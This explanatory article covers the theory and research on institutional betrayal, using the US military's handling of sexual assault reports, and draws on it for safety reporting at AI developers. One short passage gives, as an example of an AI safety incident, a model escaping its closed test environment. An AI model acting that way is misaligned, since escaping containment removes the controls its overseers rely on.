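# Institutional betrayal in the US military's handling of sexual assault reports, and its lessons for safety reporting inside AI companies

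## What is institutional betrayal, and how did it come to describe the US military?

Institutional betrayal is the harm an organisation does to people who trust or depend on it, either by failing to prevent a wrong or by responding badly when someone reports one. Psychologists developed the idea largely through research on sexual assault, and the US armed forces have become one of its standard cases. A service member who reports an assault often does so to the organisation that employs the accused, investigates the complaint and decides what follows. People who work at companies developing artificial intelligence (AI) may likewise have to report a danger to the employer that created it and controls the response.

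### Where the idea comes from

In *Institutional Betrayal and Institutional Courage*, Jennifer Freyd, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, dates the term to talks she gave in early 2008. By then she had spent more than a decade on what she calls betrayal trauma theory. It holds that abuse by someone the victim depends on does more damage than abuse by a stranger, partly because the victim needs the relationship too much to see the abuse plainly. A child who needs a parent for food and shelter, for example, has a reason not to know what the parent is doing. Freyd calls this not-knowing "betrayal blindness". It preserves the relationship but leaves the person exposed to more abuse.

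Extending the theory from parents and partners to organisations was a small step, because Freyd's 2008 definition of betrayal trauma, reproduced in the University of Oregon's *What is a Betrayal Trauma?*, already included "people or institutions" that a person needs for survival. Carly Smith, then a doctoral student at Oregon, worked with Freyd to make the idea measurable. Their fullest account of it, *Institutional Betrayal* (*American Psychologist*, 2014), defines institutional betrayal as harm that an institution does to a person who "trusts or depends upon" it.

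Under that definition, either trust or dependence is enough. A woman who has no faith in the courts may still need one to grant her a divorce, and Smith and Freyd say the courts can still betray her because she has nowhere else to go. Some later work uses a narrower definition. *Institutional Betrayal and Closeness Among Women Veteran Survivors of Military Sexual Trauma* (2022), for example, defines the harm as arising in a context of both trust and dependence. Both definitions require an existing relationship, so a factory that harms people downstream by poisoning a river betrays them in this sense only if they were already relying on it.

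Smidt, Adams-Clark and Freyd (2023) point out in *Institutional courage buffers against institutional betrayal, protects employee health* that a harassed worker relies on the company for a fair hearing as well as for income and health insurance. That dependence makes the company's response matter more and makes a complaint riskier to bring.

### Acts, omissions and patterns

An institution can betray someone by acting or by failing to act. Betrayal by omission is harder to define, because every organisation leaves many things undone. Smith and Freyd mostly mean failures to take steps that the institution had promised or that only it could take. Freyd adds the condition that the person reasonably expected to be protected.

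Their main illustration is the case of Lizzy Seeberg, a first-year student at Saint Mary's College in Indiana. Seeberg told the campus police at the neighbouring University of Notre Dame that a football player there had sexually assaulted her. She died by suicide ten days later. The police did not interview the player until two weeks after her report, which is an omission. The university later refused her parents access to the records of her complaint, which is an act. A disciplinary hearing eventually found the player "not responsible", but an institution can mishandle a report regardless of what a proper inquiry would have concluded.

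Smith and Freyd also distinguish failures that look isolated from failures that look systemic. Seeberg does not seem to have considered whether other women had received the same treatment. Six months later, another student who said that a football player had assaulted her confided in her resident assistant but decided against a formal report, citing Seeberg's experience. What had seemed an isolated failure now looked systemic. Both kinds are easy to miss or excuse, because people write off a single bad response as a misunderstanding and come to regard a systemic failure as impossible to change.

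One aggressive form of institutional betrayal is DARVO, which stands for "deny, attack, reverse victim and offender". Freyd applies the term to institutions as well as individuals, as when police accuse a person who reports a rape of lying. She thinks retaliation against whistleblowers often follows the same pattern.

### What the questionnaire asks

Researchers needed to ask people about institutional betrayal without requiring them to call it that, because the theory predicts that people who depend on an institution will have trouble applying the word to it. *Dangerous Safe Havens* (Smith and Freyd, 2013) therefore introduced the Institutional Betrayal Questionnaire, which asks whether an institution played a role in an unwanted sexual experience through any of seven kinds of conduct. The score is the number of kinds a person ticks.

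A second version has twelve items, which the table below paraphrases. *Institutional Betrayal Questionnaire* (Smith and Freyd, 2014) gives the full wording of both versions. The table's examples of camaraderie, coaches, supervisors, hospital staff, clergy and drinking charges follow situations that Smith and Freyd discuss in their 2014 article; the other examples are illustrations.

| What the institution did | Example |
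|---|---|
| Took no active steps to prevent the experience | Assault-prevention training exists on paper and nobody attends it |
| Made such experiences seem common or normal | Leaders of a unit treat sexual harassment as part of camaraderie |
| Made the experience more likely | A sports club lets coaches drive young athletes home alone |
| Made reporting difficult | The rules send complaints to the direct supervisor, who may be the offender |
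| Responded inadequately to a report | Hospital staff refuse to take down what a veteran tells them |
| Mishandled a request for disciplinary action | An investigator loses the witness statements |
| Covered up the experience | A church quietly moves an accused priest to another parish |
| Denied the experience in some way | An official tells the victim she must have misread the situation |
| Punished the person for reporting | Authorities charge the person who reported an assault with underage drinking |
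| Suggested that the matter could affect its reputation | A dean asks a student to think what the news would do to the college |
| Left the person feeling no longer valued | A manager stops inviting the complainant to meetings she used to run |
| Made it hard to remain a member | A sailor must keep standing watch with the man she reported |

The list reaches well beyond the handling of complaints. Its first three items concern conditions before anything happened, and someone who never told anyone can still tick those, as well as the item about reporting being difficult. The second version is also more exact about retaliation, replacing punishment "for this experience" with punishment for *reporting* it.

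Smith and Freyd describe the instrument as a census or checklist, and it has a checklist's weaknesses. Losing one's rank over a report adds one point to the score, the same as a missing prevention programme. A respondent may suspect a cover-up but have no way of knowing whether one happened. Researchers also alter the list to suit the people they are studying. Dufour (2026) notes in *Development, Reliability, and Initial Validation of the Fear of Institutional Betrayal Questionnaire* that nearly every study using the questionnaire has modified it, so scores from different studies do not always reflect the same things. In Dufour's own variant, written for universities, respondents report what they *expect* their institution to do, and bystanders and would-be whistleblowers can have such expectations too.

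### Why the military fits

From the start, the questionnaire's instructions listed "the military" and "a military unit" among the institutions a respondent might have in mind, although its first respondents were college students. In their 2014 article, Smith and Freyd discussed the armed forces mostly by applying their concept to other researchers' work on sexual assault in the military.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to former service members, formally recognised the term "military sexual trauma" in 1992, according to *Mental health outcomes associated with military sexual trauma in serving and ex-servicewomen* (Obradovic, Rabin and colleagues, 2025). The VA's *Military sexual trauma (MST)* describes it as sexual assault or threatening sexual harassment during military service. The person may have been on or off duty, on or off base, and the offender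 may be a civilian, according to *Mechanisms of Moral Injury Following Military Sexual Trauma and Combat* (Frankfurt, DeBeer and colleagues, 2018). Veterans can receive VA treatment for the effects even if they did not report the incident at the time.

Military sexual trauma refers to what happened to the person, while institutional betrayal refers to what the institution did or failed to do about it. The first can occur without the second. VA researchers adopted the newer term after others had coined it. In a 2016 study supported by the VA, *Perceptions of Institutional Betrayal Predict Suicidal Self-Directed Violence Among Veterans*, Monteith, Bahraini and colleagues, including Carly Smith, questioned 49 veterans with military sexual trauma in a VA health care setting. Researchers use such studies to examine whether a bad response by the institution worsens the harm of the assault. Institutional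 betrayal is not a medical condition, and CIPSRT, a Canadian institute for public safety research, notes that neither of the main diagnostic manuals lists it.

The concept fits the military mainly because service members depend so heavily on the institution. They typically commit to two to six years, and walking away early is an offence under military law, whereas an office worker who loses faith in an employer can at least resign. *Fallout* (Grant, Woodyatt and colleagues, 2025), a study of Australian veterans, describes people who rely on the armed forces for pay, health care and career advancement, and who have reshaped their identity around belonging. A betrayal can affect all of these at once.

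Service members often live, work and socialise on the same small base, as *An Overview of Sexual Trauma in the U.S. Military* describes, and a posting can put them far from family and old friends. The offender may be a comrade or the commanding officer whose job was to protect the survivor, and the survivor may have to keep dealing with that person even off duty. A general quoted by the 315th Airlift Wing spoke of "blue-on-blue assaults", borrowing the military's term for friendly fire.

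The armed forces also run their own criminal justice system, so the organization that employs both parties also investigates and tries the accused. A victim can choose a confidential "restricted" report, which provides care without an investigation, or an "unrestricted" report, which starts an investigation and notifies the command. Smith and Freyd add that, in military culture, strict hierarchies leave few ways to complain about a leader, and concern for a unit's cohesion can take priority over investigating a report. Training in loyalty and self-sacrifice also discourages reporting, because someone who reports a comrade can seem to be the one who divided the unit.

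Many of the victims who spoke to the Pentagon's independent review commission in 2021 had dreamt all their lives of a military career and wanted to stay in even after an assault, according to a passage from its report quoted by Federal News Network. Betrayal trauma theory fits them at least as well as it fits victims who are eager to leave, because it concerns harm within a relationship that the victim wants or needs to keep.

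### Institutional courage

Freyd proposed institutional courage as the opposite of institutional betrayal in a 2014 opinion article about campus sexual violence. It is an institution's commitment to seek the truth about harm and protect the people who depend on it, even when doing so is unpleasant, risky or costly in the short term. One of Freyd's examples is an anonymous survey of how many members have suffered abuse, which takes courage because a university that publishes the results may look worse than a rival that never asked. Another is Oregon State University's public apology to Brenda Tracy, a rape survivor whose report it had handled badly more than a decade before. The university then hired her to advise it on sexual assault.

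Institutional courage requires more than the absence of betrayal. A company that neither punishes complainants nor investigates their complaints has avoided one item on the checklist, but it hasn't shown courage. Courage and betrayal can also occur in the same case, as when a sympathetic manager acts on a report that the legal department is trying to bury. Smidt and colleagues therefore measure courage with a separate 18-item questionnaire. Freyd founded the Center for Institutional Courage, which promotes the idea. She and her collaborators also did much of the research, so the concept has had fewer outside tests than its wide use might suggest.

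### Safety incidents at AI developers

The language of institutional betrayal has spread from sexual violence to workplace danger. In interviews for *Institutional Courage in Healthcare*, a project with veterans exposed to airborne hazards, one veteran described filing safety complaints that nobody acted on. The veteran said a commander threatened dismissal if the complaints continued, and reported later losing the job.

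At an AI developer, a safety incident is an event in which an AI system, or the people running it, caused or nearly caused harm or broke a safety commitment. Examples include a model escaping its closed test environment, or the company releasing a model before finishing promised tests, even if no one was hurt. Researchers who test models for dangerous abilities might notice first, or engineers watching a training run, or security staff who see odd activity on an account. Employees who read users' complaints may spot harm that the tests missed, and a broken promise may be visible only to someone in policy or legal work who remembers it. Much of the evidence these employees would need is in logs, test results and internal messages that belong to their employer, though how closely their position resembles a service member's is a separate question.

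## Does a bad response by the institution make the harm worse?

Sexual assault can do lasting damage whatever happens afterwards. According to the theory of institutional betrayal, if two people suffer similar assaults and the institution protects one but fails the other, the person it failed should end up in worse health. Researchers have tested this mostly by asking survivors what the institution did and how they are feeling now.

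### The first test

Smith and Freyd ran the first test for their 2013 article, with 345 women at a large public university in the north-western United States. The women signed up for course credit without knowing the study's subject. Of these women, 233 reported at least one unwanted sexual experience, ranging from verbal pressure to physical force. Smith and Freyd compared these 233 women's answers on the betrayal questionnaire with their scores for six groups of symptoms common after trauma, such as anxiety, depression and poor sleep.

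Of the 233 women, 46% reported some form of institutional betrayal. Betrayal by itself did not predict any of the six groups of symptoms once Smith and Freyd controlled for how many kinds of unwanted experience each woman had had. But symptoms rose more steeply with the number of kinds of experience among women who reported more betrayal. That is roughly what one would expect if betrayal made an assault more harmful.

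Smith and Freyd report the interaction for four groups of symptoms: anxiety, dissociation (feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings), sexual problems and a set of symptoms typical of sexual abuse. But their results table marks it as statistically significant only for anxiety and the sexual abuse symptoms. There was no sign of it for depression or sleep problems.

The effects were also small. The article's abstract reports that the whole statistical model explained 10% to 17% of the variation in symptoms, but that model included the unwanted experiences themselves. The simple correlation between betrayal and any group of symptoms was never higher than .16, where 1 is a perfect match, so betrayal alone accounted for less than 3% of the variation between women.

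Fifty women in this sample said that an institution had made such experiences seem like no big deal, and 39 said that it had made them more likely. Only nine reported an inadequate response to a complaint, and five reported being punished. The study therefore bears mainly on an institution's climate before an assault, not on how it handles complaints. None of the women named the military as the institution that had betrayed them.

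### Studies of veterans

Studies of military samples address the question more directly. In their 2016 study of 49 veterans in VA care, Monteith and colleagues found that those who reported more betrayal had worse depression and more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people relive a trauma, avoid reminders of it and stay constantly on alert. They also had higher odds of having attempted suicide since the trauma, but not of having had suicidal thoughts. This is odd because people who attempt suicide have usually thought about it first, and it may be due to chance in so small a group. Among the veterans who had experienced sexual assault, the link with PTSD symptoms was not statistically significant.

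In a much larger study, *Institutional betrayal following military sexual trauma is associated with more severe depression* (2019), Andresen and colleagues looked for signs of betrayal in what 679 servicewomen and women veterans had written about their trauma in their own words, rather than using a checklist. Women whose accounts included betrayal had more severe depression and more severe PTSD symptoms of several kinds: reliving the trauma, avoiding reminders, negative thoughts and moods, and agitation such as irritability or trouble concentrating. Nobody had prompted the women with a list of institutional failings, which is a strength, but a woman who still feels badly hurt by her commander's response is probably more likely to mention it.

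Monteith also led *Institutional Betrayal and Closeness Among Women Veteran Survivors of Military Sexual Trauma*, a secondary analysis of national survey data from 229 women. Those who reported more betrayal again had worse PTSD and depression, and higher odds of both suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts during or after their service. Monteith's team found no link with non-suicidal self-injury or substance misuse. This is mildly reassuring, because if the other links only reflected some women answering every question negatively, betrayal would probably have been linked to these outcomes too.

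The researchers in the same study expected the link between betrayal and worse symptoms to be stronger in women who had trusted, depended on or identified with the military more, but it was not. This result fits poorly with betrayal trauma theory, which holds that dependence separates betrayal from ordinary bad treatment. Nearly everyone in the armed forces may depend on them so heavily that individual differences matter little, or 229 women may have been too few to reveal the effect. But bad treatment may also hurt people about equally whether or not they trusted the institution.

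Another study found no link between betrayal and suicidal thoughts or attempts. Monteith, Holliday and colleagues, in *Identifying factors associated with suicidal ideation and suicide attempts*, questioned 108 male and female veterans with military sexual trauma, 41% of whom had attempted suicide since the trauma. They examined betrayal alongside childhood abuse, suicidal thoughts and attempts before the trauma, and negative beliefs about oneself and the world. Veterans who had attempted suicide before the trauma, or who thought badly of themselves, were more likely to have attempted it afterwards.

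This could mean that earlier studies blamed the institution for a risk that already existed. But if a commander's disbelief leads a survivor to think badly of herself, then controlling for her beliefs about herself hides part of the commander's effect.

### Survivors outside the military

*A double betrayal* (2026) covers 117 Israeli women who had survived violence by a partner and had dealt with institutions about it. Each additional point on the betrayal score was associated with 3% higher odds of clinically significant trauma symptoms (odds ratio 1.03).

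The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 50 women in 100 have serious symptoms, the odds are 1. An odds ratio of 1.03 means that each extra point on the betrayal scale goes with odds 1.03 times as high. With one extra point, just under 51 women in 100 would have serious symptoms. With ten, the odds would be about 1.34 times as high, and the number would be about 57. An odds ratio can therefore look small or large depending on the length of the scale. It also compares different women who reported different amounts of betrayal, so it does not measure what would happen to one woman if the police treated her worse.

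Among students, some other likely explanations do not fully account for the link. In *Contextual Factors Associated with Posttraumatic Stress Among Campus Sexual Assault Survivors*, Adams-Clark and Freyd (2026) surveyed 245 survivors who had told a friend or relative about an assault. They found that betrayal by the university was still associated with more post-traumatic stress after controlling for self-blame and avoidant habits, such as drinking to escape distress.

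Smidt and colleagues found a similar pattern in employees who had experienced sexual harassment at work. Those who reported more betrayal had more symptoms of depression and anxiety and more physical complaints, although the correlation with physical complaints was a modest .24. Institutional courage had no significant simple correlation with any of the three. *When Institutions Betray*, by the campaign group I Have The Right To, summarises a review of research on institutional betrayal that also lists links with burnout and absence from work.

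### Does betrayal put people off seeking help?

A survivor who no longer trusts the institution may avoid care that would help, which would prolong the harm. Obradovic and colleagues cite Holliday and Monteith as saying that distrust of the military leads survivors to disengage from health services associated with it. *Women veterans' experiences of veteran-specific support services*, an international review, identifies 17 papers in which bad experiences during service discouraged women from using services for veterans. Some survivors of military sexual trauma felt "trapped" because the VA seemed so much like the military, even though it is a separate department from the armed forces.

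The review also lists institutional betrayal as a barrier to care, drawing on *Institutional betrayal and help-seeking among women survivors of military sexual trauma* (Monteith, Holliday and colleagues, 2021). Most student survivors avoid campus services, and *Factors of Institutional Betrayal Associated with PTSD Symptoms* (Adams-Clark, Harsey and Freyd, 2024) links betrayal with barriers to using them.

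Records of who gets treatment are less discouraging. *State of the Knowledge of VA Military Sexual Trauma Research*, a survey by Galovski, Street and colleagues, reports that post-9/11 veterans with military sexual trauma were more likely than other veterans to start PTSD treatment and to finish it. In residential programmes, they dropped out at about the same rate as other patients. The VA asks its patients about military sexual trauma and treats the effects free of charge, which may overcome some of the reluctance that survivors describe in interviews. But these figures compare survivors with other veterans, so they don't show whether survivors whom the military betrayed use less care than those it treated well.

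Bruce, Little and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison at their trauma clinic between 57 patients who had experienced institutional betrayal in various settings and 57 who had not. In the first group, 37% completed treatment, compared with 53% in the second. Betrayed patients were also more likely to leave by the third session, when therapists typically first ask patients to confront reminders of the trauma. But many patients in both groups felt better, and the difference in completion comes to about nine people. There is fairly good evidence that betrayal makes survivors wary of care, but only weak evidence that it reduces the care they get.

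### Is betrayal the cause?

Most studies of betrayal and health are cross-sectional, meaning they question people once. Research on military sexual trauma in general has the same weakness. In a review by Obradovic and colleagues, 54 of the 63 studies of servicewomen and women veterans were cross-sectional, and only five followed people over time. The reviewers rated nine of the 63 as good or excellent.

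In a single survey, a link between institutional betrayal and worse symptoms could run in either direction. Someone with severe PTSD may remember a commander's clumsy question as an accusation, or go over the investigation so often that its failures stand out. *Institutional Betrayal: Who Is Most Vulnerable?* used the symptoms of 404 sexual assault survivors to predict betrayal, rather than the reverse, and found that those with more severe PTSD symptoms were more likely to report it. Veterans may also be describing events from decades earlier. The same person usually describes both the institution's response and their own symptoms, so a low mood on the day of the survey can affect both.

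Another possibility is that worse assaults draw worse responses. A rape by a popular sergeant may be more traumatic, and more tempting to cover up, than a crude remark by a stranger. The evidence is mixed. Smith and Freyd found that women reported betrayal about equally often whether the unwanted experience involved physical force, alcohol or drugs, verbal pressure or no coercion at all. This suggests that severity isn't the whole explanation, at least among students. In the military, where the accused may outrank the victim, the effects of severity and of the response may be harder to separate.

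Researchers adjust statistically for such rival explanations, and their choice of adjustments varies a good deal. *Moral injury and peri- and post-military suicide attempts among post-9/11 veterans* (Maguen, Griffin and colleagues, 2023), the largest study in the table below, measured a wider kind of betrayal. Veterans in it were asked whether they had felt betrayed during their service in general.

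| Study | Sample | Main adjustments | What still went with betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Institutional Betrayal and Closeness Among Women Veteran Survivors of Military Sexual Trauma* | 229 women veterans | Age, education, history of military sexual assault | PTSD, depression, suicidal thoughts and attempts |
| Monteith and colleagues | 108 veterans | Earlier suicidality, childhood abuse, military sexual assault, negative beliefs | Neither suicidal thoughts nor attempts |
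| Maguen and colleagues | 14,057 veterans | Background, deployment, military sexual trauma, childhood adversity, current mental health, earlier suicidality | Suicide attempts, for women during and after service and for men during service only |
| Adams-Clark and Freyd | 245 students | Assault history, self-blame, avoidance | Post-traumatic stress |
| *A double betrayal* | 117 survivors of partner violence | Income, children with the abuser, extent of the violence, abuse by several partners | Clinically significant trauma symptoms |

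In Maguen and colleagues' study, more than half of the apparent extra risk of attempted suicide among women who reported betrayal disappeared once all the adjustments were made. These women were 2.54 times as likely as other women to have attempted suicide during service before most of the adjustments, and 1.56 times as likely after all of them. For attempts after service, the figure fell from 2.33 to 1.62.

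Even the lower figures may overstate the effect of betrayal, because people differ in ways that no questionnaire captures. They may also understate it, because they are adjusted for current PTSD and depression, which may be how betrayal causes harm.

There is some indirect evidence for a causal effect. Studies in the review by Obradovic and colleagues found more PTSD after military sexual trauma than after sexual assault in civilian life, so something about the military setting may make recovery harder. But comparisons between military sexual trauma and other interpersonal traumas found no such difference in suicidality. In post-9/11 veterans, Frankfurt and colleagues found a statistical pathway through betrayal from military sexual trauma, but not from combat, to PTSD and depression. This fits the theory, but the finding depends on the researchers' model having the events in the right order.

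A stronger study would measure people's health before any assault, ideally at enlistment. It would record the details of the assault and use case files as well as the survivor's memory to establish how the institution responded, so that a lost witness statement would count even if the survivor didn't know about it. It would include people who never went to a clinic and follow everyone for years. Some campus researchers have begun repeating their surveys after a few months, but this helps less if the betrayal happened before the first survey.

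Large, long-term follow-up studies are feasible. I.M. Matters (2025) describes a study that followed about five million VA patients aged 50 or over for a median of 7.3 years. Those who had screened positive for military sexual trauma at the start had a higher risk of suicide attempts and of death by suicide or overdose. But the VA's two screening questions cover only the harassment or assault itself, so they cannot distinguish survivors the military helped from those it punished.

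Researchers cannot ethically assign survivors to a bad response at random, but they can randomise attempts to repair one. *Who Should Address Healthcare Institutional Betrayal and How?* (Richie, Langhinrichsen-Rohling and colleagues, 2026) did this for betrayal in health care. An empathetic apology from the clinician and a change in the organisation's practices were both particularly effective at restoring trust in the care team, and the organisational change did most to reduce people's expectation that they would avoid care in future. This is good evidence that an institution's behaviour affects trust, but expecting to avoid care is not a health outcome. The association between betrayal and poorer health is well supported, most consistently for PTSD and depression, but nobody has yet established how much of the harm the institution's response causes.

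## How does the military take reports of sexual assault, and who controls each step?

Many people make decisions about a report of sexual assault in the military, and only some of them answer to the victim's commander. A junior sailor who reports that a petty officer in her unit assaulted her may deal with a response coordinator, a criminal investigator, her own lawyer, a prosecutor and an inspector general before the case ends. Her commander will still make several of the decisions that affect her most.

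### Choosing how to report

The sailor would normally start with a sexual assault response coordinator, who explains her options and arranges care, or with a victim advocate, who supports her through the process. Both have traditionally worked within the chain of command, and many advocates did the job alongside their ordinary duties. In July 2024 the Pentagon approved a plan to move coordinators and advocates out of the chain of command and make most of the jobs full-time.

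That move is unfinished. In September 2025, the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name) had to exempt these jobs from a hiring freeze, according to its *Annual Report on Sexual Assault in the Military* (2026). Officials who had visited five installations in Japan, South Korea and Guam a month earlier found gaps that limited the programme, particularly for deployed forces. Whether the sailor's coordinator answers to her commander may therefore depend on where she serves.

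A victim first chooses between an unrestricted report and a restricted one, which gets her care without involving investigators or her commander. A coordinator, an advocate or a health care provider can take a restricted report, and staff do not enter the suspect's identity in the military's database of reports. She can convert a restricted report into an unrestricted one at any time, but not the reverse.

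The military received 7,998 reports in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). *Appendix B*, the statistical part of the Department of War's annual report, lists 2,976 of them (37%) as still restricted at the end of the year, up from 25% in 2015. The share of restricted reports that victims converted to unrestricted fell from 24% in 2018 to 17% in 2025. A growing share of victims who report are choosing help without an investigation, which spares them exposure but leaves the military unable to act against the person they would have named.

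### Two answers to the fear of coming forward

A victim may hesitate to report because she thinks nobody will believe her word against one man's. The CATCH ("Catch a Serial Offender") programme lets her submit what she knows about the suspect anonymously. Investigators at the programme's headquarters, rather than at her own base, compare her entry with other entries and open investigations. If they find a match, they tell the sexual assault response staff, who tell her. She can then decide whether to make an unrestricted report, knowing that she is probably not the only victim.

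The Pentagon launched CATCH in August 2019 and has since widened it. Victims who have made no official report can now submit an entry through a coordinator or advocate, as can some former service members and civilian employees. In fiscal 2025 the programme received 572 submissions and produced 48 matches, bringing the totals to 3,571 submissions and 203 matches. That is roughly one match for every 12 submissions in 2025, compared with one for every 19 in the years before. The higher rate may only reflect a bigger pool, since each new entry can match any older one. A match is only a lead, and the figures do not show how many matches led to a prosecution.

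Other victims fear punishment for something they were doing at the time. The sailor may have been drinking underage or been in a relationship that the rules forbid. Under the safe-to-report policy, the military does not discipline a victim for minor misconduct connected with the assault. The policy should prevent cases like Smith and Freyd's example, in which authorities charge a victim with underage drinking.

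The commander decides whether the victim's misconduct is minor, after consulting a military lawyer, unless a special trial counsel, an independent military prosecutor, takes on the question. That prosecutor must find the misconduct "non-minor" before pursuing charges at a general or special court-martial, the two more serious kinds of military trial. The sailor therefore has to report before she can be sure that the policy covers her, and the commander she was worried about may be the one who decides.

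### Investigation, charges and discipline

An unrestricted report goes to the criminal investigators of the relevant service: the Army Criminal Investigation Division, the Naval Criminal Investigative Service or the Air Force Office of Special Investigations. These agencies belong to the same military departments as the victim and the accused, but their agents do not answer to the victim's unit commander, who must leave the investigation to them. Investigations took an average of 4.9 months in fiscal 2025, up from 3.3 months the year before.

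The sailor can also have her own military lawyer, called a special victims' counsel or, in the Navy, a victims' legal counsel. This lawyer represents her rather than the prosecution or the command, and answers to senior lawyers in the service's legal branch. Her commander has no say over the lawyer's advice, but the lawyer's career still depends on the service.

Once the investigators have finished, a special trial counsel decides whether to prosecute. These prosecutors have exclusive authority over sexual assault and certain other serious crimes committed on or after December 28, 2023. The head of each service's special trial counsel office reports directly to the civilian secretary of the military department, so neither the victim's commander nor the accused's can overrule the decision. For earlier offences, a commander ranked colonel, Navy captain or higher still decides on the most serious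 charges unless a special trial counsel takes over the case.

If the prosecutor declines to take a case to trial, it can go back to the accused's commander, who in the sailor's case is also her commander. The commander can impose nonjudicial punishment, such as a demotion or loss of pay without a trial. The commander can also issue a reprimand, start an administrative discharge to remove the person from the service, or do nothing.

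These lesser measures are now the usual outcome. In fiscal 2025 the military took action for a sexual assault offence in 1,321 cases, and in 981 of them (74%) the most serious step fell short of court-martial charges. Commanders therefore still control much of the discipline, even though Congress took the decision to prosecute away from them.

### Why commanders lost the decision to prosecute

Before 2005, victims who sought help within the military could rarely count on keeping it from their commanders. A Pentagon task force concluded in 2004 that this lack of confidentiality was discouraging people from seeking care. The following year, the Pentagon placed the first limit on commanders by introducing restricted reporting, which let victims keep the matter from them. Commanders still kept their authority over every case that did reach them.

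Military leaders defended that authority for years. They argued that commanders are responsible for everything their units do, including how members treat one another, and that troops need to see that the person who gives the orders can also punish. If lawyers took over, they said, commanders could treat sexual assault as somebody else's problem and would be harder to blame for units where assaults were common. They also argued that commanders could act in remote places and send difficult cases to trial that a cautious prosecutor might drop. The heads of the services made these arguments to the Senate in 2013, when Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed moving the decision to independent military prosecutors.

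Gillibrand's side argued that a commander has too much at stake. The accused may be someone the commander promoted or needs for the next deployment, and a public trial may reflect badly on the commander's own leadership. Few commanders have the legal training to weigh evidence in a rape case. A commander under political pressure to look tough might also send a weak case to trial, which would be unfair to the accused. Commanders had held this power for decades without solving the problem, and their superiors had seldom punished them for that failure.

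In 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin set up the Independent Review Commission on Sexual Assault in the Military. The commission found that many junior enlisted members had lost trust in their commanders' handling of sexual assault, and that senior leaders viewed their units much more favorably than junior members did. It recommended independent prosecutors for these crimes and response staff outside the chain of command. It said commanders would still be responsible for preventing assaults and protecting the people who reported them. General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior military officer, dropped his opposition to taking these prosecutions away from commanders that year because the existing approach had not worked.

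Congress passed the law creating the new prosecutors in December 2021 and gave the services two years to prepare. Shortly before the new offices took over, the military news site Task & Purpose reported that the Pentagon hoped they would restore survivors' faith in military justice.

The argument about discipline still has some merit, but it mostly supports letting commanders set standards and deal with minor misconduct. It does not justify letting them decide whether the evidence warrants a rape trial. The accountability argument is weaker, because a superior can judge commanders on whether people in their units are safe and whether those who report assaults suffer for it, no matter who brings the charges.

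### Case outcomes in fiscal 2024 and 2025

The table combines figures from the Department of War with those in the Department of Defense's *Appendix B* for fiscal 2024. It covers cases in which the military could consider action, so it leaves out those where investigators never identified a suspect (854 in fiscal 2025) or where the suspect was a civilian. Each case appears under the most serious action the military took.

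| Outcome | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases considered for action | 3,233 | 3,416 |
| Evidence supported action for any misconduct | 2,128 | 2,220 |
| Action for a sexual assault offence | 1,380 | 1,321 |
| Court-martial charges | 424 | 340 |
| Charges brought by special trial counsel | 58 | 220 |
| Charges brought by commanders | 366 | 120 |
| Nonjudicial punishment | 211 | 181 |
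| Administrative discharge | 555 | 614 |
| Other administrative action | 190 | 186 |
| Cases that went to trial | 196 | 201 |
| Convictions on at least one charge | 145 | 161 |
| Insufficient evidence to prosecute | 988 | 1,121 |

The rows from court-martial charges to convictions cover only sexual assault cases, but a conviction may be for another offence charged alongside the assault. The main text of the 2026 annual report confuses two of the other rows when it states that the military had enough evidence to discipline 65% of accused members, "1,321 cases". The 65% refers to the 2,220 cases with evidence of *any* misconduct, which might be adultery or lying to investigators. The 1,321 cases are those with action for sexual assault itself, 39% of the cases considered.

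The two years can be compared as rough totals of completed cases, but they are a poor way to judge the new prosecutors. Each column counts cases by the year they ended, and 1,880 of the 4,453 investigations completed in fiscal 2025 had opened in an earlier year. Special trial counsel automatically handle only offences from December 28, 2023 onwards, so commanders were bound to account for most of the 2024 cases. The Pentagon also extracted its data six weeks after the end of fiscal 2024 but three months after the end of fiscal 2025, which allowed more time for late entries and corrections in the 2025 data.

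Court-martial charges fell from 424 to 340, but their share of actions for sexual assault offences began falling long before the special trial counsel offices existed. Charges made up 59% of these actions in 2016, 36% in 2023, when commanders still made the decisions, and 26% in 2025. Administrative actions and discharges rose from 20% to 61% between 2016 and 2025. The drop in charges therefore does not by itself show that special trial counsel are more reluctant to charge than commanders were.

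Charges fell, but the number of trials hardly changed because fewer cases ended in dismissed charges or in a discharge that the accused requested instead of a trial. The conviction rate rose from 74% to 80%, as one would expect if the prosecutors were choosing stronger cases. But with only about 200 trials a year, the increase could easily be chance. Task & Purpose reported that the Pentagon would not be able to judge the change for nearly three years.

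### Transfers and retaliation complaints

While the case goes on, the sailor may still be working beside the man she accused. If she has made an unrestricted report, she can ask for an expedited transfer to another unit or base. Her unit commander has five days to answer. If the commander refuses, she can appeal to the first general or admiral above the commander, who also has five days to answer.

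Both decisions stay within the chain of command, but refusals are rare. Commanders approved all but 20 of the 687 requests victims made in fiscal 2025. The Pentagon expects most transfers to another base to happen within 30 days of approval, but the services reported administrative delays. A transfer also means that the victim is the one who leaves her friends and job.

If someone punishes a victim for reporting, where she can complain depends on the type of punishment. Complaints of reprisal, meaning action against her career such as a bad evaluation or a blocked promotion, can go to an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct within the government. The Defense Department's inspector general is outside the victim's chain of command, but inspectors general within a service work for its leaders. Complaints of ostracism and maltreatment, such as shunning or bullying by colleagues,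 may go to criminal investigators, other military police, or a unit commander. A complaint about the atmosphere in a unit can therefore go to the commander responsible for it.

The services received only 57 official reports of retaliation linked to sexual assault cases in fiscal 2025. The reports that identified anyone named 35 alleged retaliators, 22 of whom were superiors in the complainant's chain of command. The services did not open an investigation in 27 of the 57 cases, usually because the complaint did not meet the threshold for retaliation. They referred another 13 to the Defense Department's inspector general. The services completed eight investigations during the year, one of which identified a retaliator for possible discipline.

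Complainants got some help even without a finding in their favour. The military took some action in 48 of the 57 cases. Most often, the command monitored the situation or supported the person directly, though monitoring may not reassure someone whose complaint is about the command. In 13 cases the command stepped in to end the bad treatment, and in three the military reversed a punishment or other unfavourable decision.

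The Defense Department's inspector general, who also takes complaints directly, received 66 about reprisal or restriction connected with sexual assault reports. (Restriction means trying to stop someone from contacting an inspector general or Congress.) The office closed 85 such cases during the year, including some from earlier years, and substantiated none of them:

| How the inspector general closed the case | Cases |
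|---|---|
| Closed after evaluation, without an investigation | 63 |
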